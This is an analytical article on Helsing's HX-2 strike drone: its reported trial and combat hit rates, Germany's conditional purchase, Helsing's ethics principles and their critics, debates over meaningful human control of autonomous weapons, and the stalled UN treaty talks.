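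Helsing brought 17 HX-2s to Project Flytrap, an American exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, where they scored 15 hits and two near-misses. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) takes this count from the American news site Axios. A Helsing representative confirmed that the trial had gone well. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, told Axios that soldiers had also used the drone for reconnaissance and that it could find and track targets under jamming, but his published remarks do not include the count. The figure of 15 hits from 17 drones is therefore plausible, but the US Army has not publicly confirmed it.

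Fifteen hits in 17 is a hit rate of 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 99%, which barely overlaps the interval for the Ukrainian deployments. If the HX-2 had the same hit rate in both places, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so something other than chance probably caused it.

Helsing had six months to improve the drone between the ministry's presentation and the exercise. Conditions also differed, since the crew in Lithuania was not under attack and Russian forces in Ukraine constantly change their jamming. Miller noted that Helsing had come "in force", with hardware and software engineers. Their presence is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Helsing staff also took part in the front-line tests in Ukraine.

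Helsing's latest perfect score comes from trials that the European Defence Agency and the Portuguese armed forces held in Portugal from 21 September to 14 October 2026. The company reported a "100% strike rate" over three weeks, including against moving targets, according to Rozouvan's (2026) article for the defence publisher Janes, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. Satellite navigation was unavailable throughout, even at the target.

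That is a useful test of the HX-2's camera navigation, but jamming satellite signals is different from jamming the radio link that carries video to the operator, and the complaint in the Ukrainian document was about the video. Helsing did not tell Janes that the Portuguese had jammed the link too, and the article doesn't say how many attempts were made. If there were three, a perfect score would be compatible with a true hit rate of 30%.

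### What reporters and crews saw at the front

The most independent account of the HX-2 in combat comes from a DW reporter who watched a Ukrainian crew use it near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The crew had picked a day with clear weather and planned to send the drone several dozen kilometres behind Russian lines. When the order came, the motor would not start. The drone had trouble connecting to the ground station, which the unit's senior sergeant said happened occasionally. It took off on the second attempt, but clouds had moved in by then. The pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew broke off the flight.

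The crew hit a truck on its next mission, after the reporter had left. The soldiers showed DW a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike and attributed the hit to better weather. This fits the way the HX-2 navigates, since its camera has to see the ground. It also suggests that the system does not work on every overcast day, although Helsing says it works in "limited visibility".

One flight is almost no evidence of the hit rate, but the crew's comments are informative. The pilot liked the drone's speed and agility, which make it harder to shoot down. He said it could find targets by itself but could not tell whether a target was already destroyed. So by March at least, this crew's drones had some of the software that the ministry had described as missing in its presentation. He also said that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare. The soldiers knew of other faults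 that they did not want to make public.

The senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, is apparently the same man who had complained to Bloomberg about the HF-1's price. He told DW that the HF-1 had done badly at first, but that Helsing had listened to criticism and improved it, and that it had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He wanted to keep working with the HX-2 and thought the Russians had nothing comparable. His praise carries some weight because he had been a critic, but his 50% is an estimate from one part of the front, and he did not say whether it included failed launches. At the prices he gave in 2025, a 50% hit rate would make the HF-1 better value only if the cheaper drone hit less than 7% of the time.

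Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was still adapting them to Russian jamming. It did not answer when DW asked for the current hit rate at the end of April.

A later video by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, is more favourable to the drone. Soldiers of the 59th Brigade said that about 80% of the drones they launched hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. They blamed the misses on faulty catapult launches and severe signal loss. Because the misses include failed launches, the 80% seems to cover every attempt, which makes it more impressive than the same rate among only the drones that reached the target area. The crew had also destroyed a Russian rocket launcher parked far behind the front. However, the soldiers gave no total, and a state broadcaster has reason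 to show a donated weapon working.

In October 2026 an unnamed "defence industry source" told Janes that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. The source spoke of "our end-users" and so probably works for Helsing or a supplier. The number is possible. At most a few dozen HX-2s had flown by late January, so nearly all the missions must have taken place in the next eight and a half months. Two thousand missions would mean about 235 a month, which deliveries of several hundred a month could sustain. But a mission can end in a miss or an aborted flight, so the figure shows growing use but doesn't measure the hit rate.

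The source attributed the demand to many other drones' dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which does not work near Donetsk because of Russian jamming. The HX-2 has its own radio link. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) reports that SpaceX has also stopped its terminals from working at speeds above about 160 km/h, and the HX-2 can fly faster than that. These are good reasons for a unit to want the drone even if its hit rate is mediocre. The Ukrainian site Defense Express, which 24 Канал cites, cautions that the claims made to Janes are hard to check. For comparison, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet strike drones in the summer of 2026 alone.

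### Germany's own order

Germany was deciding whether to buy the HX-2 for its own army while these reports were coming out. The ministry planned to spend €267.7 million on 4,350 drones, with options for up to 20,000 more, and to pay 15% in advance. That is about €61,500 per drone, but the sum also covers warheads, simulators, training equipment and ground stations, so it cannot be compared with Karpiuk's price for an HF-1. Together with a similar purchase from Stark, another German start-up, the plan came to €536 million, according to The Insider's *Germany plans to buy €536 [sic] worth of kamikaze drones*.

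Parliament released the money on 25 February 2026 but attached conditions. The army may buy the drones in series only after they have passed qualification, the full set of tests for military use. As of November the firm orders covered only the drones needed for those tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which relies on the German trade site Hartpunkt. Helsing therefore has yet to earn most of the roughly €269 million that Sacra reported for the first order. The contracts also let the army withdraw under defined criteria and require the makers to keep improving the drones, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026).

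These terms suggest that parliament took the Ukrainian results seriously but did not regard them as final. Wiegold (2026) explains in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* that the ministry is deliberately buying, testing and training at the same time. German soldiers will therefore train on a weapon that its maker is still developing. This would normally count as a procurement failure, but the ministry planned for it because it considers time scarcer than money.

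In the week of 9 November 2026, the army fired HX-2s with live warheads at hard targets at its Meppen test centre. The procurement office announced that the drone had passed, but it did not publish the number of shots or the success rate, as Höller (2026) points out in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. The office has no stake in Helsing, but it chose this weapon and wants to field it quickly.

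The live-fire tests covered the attack from the approach to the explosion. Most of the known problems in Ukraine occurred before that stage, with the catapult launch, the video link and the search for a target. Passing the tests at Meppen is good evidence that the HX-2 can hit a tank and that its warhead works, which few critics had disputed.

Soldiers of the 45th Armoured Brigade first used loitering munitions in an exercise in Lithuania that month, according to the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). The rest of the qualification process was still under way at the time, and the brigade is due to receive the weapons from 2027.

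## The moral dispute: Helsing's ethics principles and its critics

Helsing says it sells only to democracies and that people decide on attacks. Some of its moral critics object that these limits are weak, and others that the company should not make such weapons at all. Better hit rates would not satisfy these critics, and some would find a drone that never missed more worrying.

### Published principles, unpublished rules

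Helsing writes in its ethics statement that it puts "particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with". It has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for judging possible customer countries. Contrary Research sums this up as selling exclusively to democracies. The statement does not include the guidelines, a list of countries Helsing has accepted or turned down, or the name of whoever makes the final decision.

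A quantitative guideline could be a minimum score in a ranking such as EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the group that publishes *The Economist*. A strict minimum would be awkward in a case like Ukraine, whose soldiers use Helsing's drones in combat. The country did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because it was under martial law. Some room for judgement therefore makes sense, but outsiders cannot tell whether Helsing uses it only in such cases.

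Helsing also does not promise in its ethics statement that a person will approve every attack. It mentions the human in the loop there only to discuss how well that person can check an AI. It promises human approval only for particular products, such as the HX-2 and Clarity, and could drop it from a later version of either without contradicting its published principles.

Helsing holds regular ethics workshops, where staff discuss difficult cases before they arise, and says ethics comes up in nearly every job interview. Its employees may be the most effective check on the company, because it depends on engineers who could work elsewhere. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Pentagon contract after the staff protest that Reil found hard to understand. But people who joined Helsing to work on weapons are less likely to object than Google's engineers were.

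Helsing's main moral argument is that societies which care about ethics "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". If democracies don't build these systems, they will have to do without them or buy them from someone who has already settled the ethical trade-offs. This is a fairly strong case for Europe having its own military AI, since European restraint would not have stopped Russia from using the Lancet drone. It is a weaker case for any particular limit on that AI, because if an enemy's drones attacked faster without human approval for each strike, the same reasoning would favour removing the approval from Helsing's drones too.

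Helsing names no outside body that checks whether it keeps to its principles, and breaking them would not in itself carry a legal penalty. Governments can demand more through their contracts, but it is unclear how much they do. Members of parliament from the AfD, an opposition party, asked whether the German army makes companies such as Helsing disclose their source code. In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the German government answered only that it takes contractual precautions for key technologies. The procurement office has since received the source code for the combat cloud's operating system, but only for that one project.

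Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that defence organisations have skipped a step between stating principles and writing guidance on how to apply them. Helsing's public statement has a similar gap. The company wants the technology to be "understandable, transparent and auditable", but the statement doesn't specify how much speed engineers should give up so that an operator has time to look.

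### Machines that choose whom to kill

Campaigners against autonomous weapons hold that a machine should never select a person to kill, partly because it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. A drone cannot be held responsible, its programmers did not pick the target, and the commander who sent it may have been unable to foresee the error. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, insists that responsibility in war remains with humans. When AfD members asked the German government who would be liable if a software fault led an autonomous system to attack civilians, it replied that it could assess this only in a specific case.

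The problem gets worse as the software becomes more complicated. Overton (2026) warns in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, that AI systems are becoming harder to understand just as armies use them more for targeting. An officer who cannot find out why the software chose the wrong target will struggle to prevent another mistake.

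The laws of war also require judgements that are hard to automate. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. Software can learn to recognise a tank, but whether destroying it justifies the danger to a family sheltering next door depends on the situation. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, describes autonomous weapons as legal in principle but limited in making such complex judgements. Supporters reply that machines can be faster and more precise than people and make fewer mistakes.

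Most definitions of an autonomous weapon describe a system that, once activated, searches for, selects and attacks targets without a person steering it or confirming each attack. The HX-2 falls outside that definition as long as an operator must confirm the target. The campaigners' objection therefore applies to Helsing's current drone only if the confirmation is a formality.

### Opposition to the purchase itself

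The Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a German research association close to the peace movement, opposes the army's purchase of strike drones altogether, so no approval procedure could meet its objection.

Schwarz offers a reason that peace researchers could share. She would rather ask whether current policy is "likely to propel us into a more violent future" than how to make weapons comply with the law. If Russia matched the huge stock of autonomous systems that Helsing recommends for the German army, both sides could have more weapons and less time to think in a crisis.

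AfD members asked about such an arms race too. The German government answered that credible deterrence, including AI-supported loitering munitions, is essential to Germany's security. The disagreement is about what Russia would do if Europe armed less. The invasion of Ukraine is evidence against relying on restraint, but it doesn't show how many drones it would take to deter another attack.

### The Spotify boycotts

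Musicians objected to Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek's investments in Helsing. Some turned against Spotify after the first, in 2021, and the protest grew after his firm Prima Materia led the 2025 funding round. Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack were among the bands that announced they were leaving Spotify. Massive Attack complained that fans' money and musicians' work ended up funding "lethal, dystopian technologies".

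Another band, Xiu Xiu, wrongly wrote that Spotify itself puts music money into AI war drones; Prima Materia made the investment. A Spotify employee correctly replied to Massive Attack that Spotify and Helsing are "two totally separate companies". But Ek made his fortune with Spotify, so the musicians have a point when they say their work helped make the investment possible.

Some boycotters also believed that Israel was using Helsing's technology in Gaza. *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact check by the European Broadcasting Union, found no evidence of this. It traces part of the confusion to Massive Attack, which announced it was leaving Spotify alongside its support for No Music for Genocide, a campaign to withdraw music from the Israeli market. The band said the two causes were separate, but many people treated them as one. Others pointed to Saab, which owns part of Helsing and has suppliers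 in Israel, but buying parts from Israeli companies does not give Israel access to Helsing's software.

Helsing stated in September 2025 that European countries were using its technology for deterrence, and that its only use in war was in Ukraine. The company's own statement is limited evidence, but the EBU found nothing to contradict it. Helsing's rule of selling only to democracies would be a poor guarantee, however, because Israel holds competitive elections and Helsing could say that selling to it follows the rule. Many of the boycotters care about how a country fights, which the rule does not cover.

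The boycott has had little visible effect on Spotify, whose paid subscriptions grew by 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Ek announced that he would step down as chief executive in January 2026, but Spotify said this had nothing to do with the controversy.

### Is the operator's confirmation real control?

One of the best reasons for doubt comes from Helsing itself, which writes that a person's ability to check an AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, screen design and how reliable the AI seems. Conditions would be poor in the kind of war Helsing is preparing for. One operator can control several HX-2s, and if ten of them find targets within the same minute, the operator has six seconds for each. Operators of the early HX-2s in Ukraine may also have had little to judge by, because the camera and video link were poor.

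Excessive trust is harder to fix than a bad camera, because people trust software more as it improves. Suppose, as an invented example, the software picks the wrong object in 50 of 1,000 attacks. An alert operator who notices half of these errors lets 25 through, while a tired one who notices a tenth lets 45 through. If better software makes only 10 errors, the tired operator lets 9 through. Supporters of autonomy would call this progress because there are fewer wrong attacks. Opponents would answer that the operator now does almost nothing but will still be blamed for the nine wrong attacks.

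Both sides have a point, because they want different things from human control. Good software with a weak human check can make fewer errors than worse software with a strong one, but a low error rate doesn't satisfy those who want a person to truly make the decision to kill.

Scholars usually discuss this as "meaningful human control". *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) treats it as one remedy alongside design limits and oversight throughout the system's life. This approach spreads control over testing, planning and supervision, so that less depends on one tired operator. The risk is that many people have some control but no one makes the decision. *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (Marxsen, 2026) notes that meaningful human control still needs a more precise definition.

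The Bundestag research service breaks it down into criteria that include understanding the system, predicting what it will do and being able to intervene effectively. Intervention is a particular problem with the HX-2, because nobody can call the drone back if jamming cuts the link during the final attack. If the operator confirms a target from two kilometres away, the drone needs more than half a minute to reach it at 220 km/h, and a civilian car could drive up in that time.

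An operator's confirmation can be real control if the operator has enough time, a clear picture and a good idea of how often the software is wrong. The hit rates that Helsing cites do not show whether operators have such control, because a strike on the wrong vehicle may still count as a hit. A better test would mix in wrong targets and measure how often operators reject them.

Helsing could technically remove the confirmation step, so the limit lasts only as long as the company and its customers want it. Ukraine chose less automation when it turned down the HX-2's target recognition, but a customer under more pressure could ask for more automation.

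### Can a sale to a democracy go wrong later?

Helsing judges a customer before the sale, but weapons can outlast the government that bought them. If an authoritarian government took over, Helsing could stop deliveries and software updates. The drones already delivered would still fly, though they would gradually become less useful as opponents changed their jamming.

Helsing's other promise, sovereignty, makes this problem worse. EconoTimes reports that customers control Clarity's data and operations. The German procurement office can adapt the combat cloud's code itself. This protects customers from a supplier that might switch off their software. But Helsing cannot give customers full independence and also keep a veto over how they use its products, so it probably could not switch off the software if one of them stopped being a democracy.

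The buyer and the user of a weapon can also be different states. Germany pays for drones that Ukraine uses, although Helsing knew and accepted this from the start. Sales through partners are less clear, because Saab puts Helsing's software into its own products and chooses its own customers, and Helsing does not specify in its ethics statement whether its rule covers those customers.

Governments have more power here than Helsing. The German government decides on each sensitive export individually and considers how the receiving country intends to use it. German weapons licences usually also require the buyer to ask before passing the weapons on. These rules are legally binding, but they allow sales to countries that are not democracies, and Germany has licensed arms exports to Gulf monarchies. Helsing's customer rule is therefore stricter than the law, provided the company keeps to it.

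### What German policy allows

Germany has loosened its policy on human control of weapons. In 2020 the government told members of parliament that a person must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the newsroom Correctiv, contrasts this with the new AI policy of the defence ministry (BMVg), which distinguishes human control from human interaction. The ministry says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires it. It thinks combat in the air or at sea, far from civilians, may require less human interaction than combat in a city.

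The ministry gave Eckert two examples. A ship's defence system, once a person has released it, could fight off missiles, drones and attack boats by itself. Weapons could also lay suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction, to help rescue soldiers who are cut off. The ship's system is easier to justify, since people may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. Firing on enemy positions is more troubling because there are likely to be people in them. The ministry would not say which steps of an attack a person must always carry out.

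However, the BMVg sets conditions. Soldiers must have suitable training, understand how the weapon behaves and be able to judge its reliability. They must define the mission's aim, target types, area and duration. Someone in the chain of command must take responsibility for the decision to use the weapon and for any violation of the laws of war. Germany must also review whether a new weapon complies with international law before introducing it, as the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires.

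These conditions are more specific than anything in Helsing's ethics statement, and Helsing has to build weapons that let the army meet them. But none of them requires an operator to confirm each target, so the HX-2's confirmation step goes beyond what German policy requires, and the ministry could ask for a version without it. Such a change is more likely for the CA-1, because the ministry names air combat as a setting that may need less human interaction.

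EU law would not prevent this, because the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes. The BMVg also expects to adjust its ethical principles where necessary, partly to face an enemy whose conduct conflicts with German values. Those adjustments could tighten or loosen its limits, but an army under attack is more likely to loosen them.

The Bundesregierung still rejects fully autonomous weapons and supports an international ban on them, but it uses the term narrowly, for weapons beyond human control. An HX-2 that chose which tank to attack, within an area and period set by a commander, might well fall outside that category. The Bundeswehr (2026) assures the public that people will continue to make the important decisions, but the value of that assurance depends on which decisions it considers important. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen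 offen*, accuses Germany of leaving the door open to lethal autonomous weapons and wants humans to keep control of every step in the use of military force.

### The UN talks

An international treaty could set firmer limits, but states are not close to agreeing on one. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 an expert group adopted a report on what an agreement might contain, according to a UN transcript. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Fersen writes that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night.

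The convention's members met again in Geneva in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters repeatedly weakened the text to win over the two opponents, Russia and the United States (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding.

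The convention's 128 member states will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Either Russia or the United States can still block a binding text then.

Even a treaty might have changed little for the HX-2. The Bundestag research service describes a two-part approach in which states would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration. A drone that hunts tanks in a fixed area for a limited time could remain legal, perhaps even without an operator's confirmation. The ban would matter more to Helsing if a customer wanted a drone to select infantry as targets by itself.

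Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. If Germany joined such a treaty, the rules would apply to Helsing through procurement contracts and export licences. Russia would almost certainly stay out, so the German government would have to decide whether to accept limits that its most likely opponent would not be bound by.
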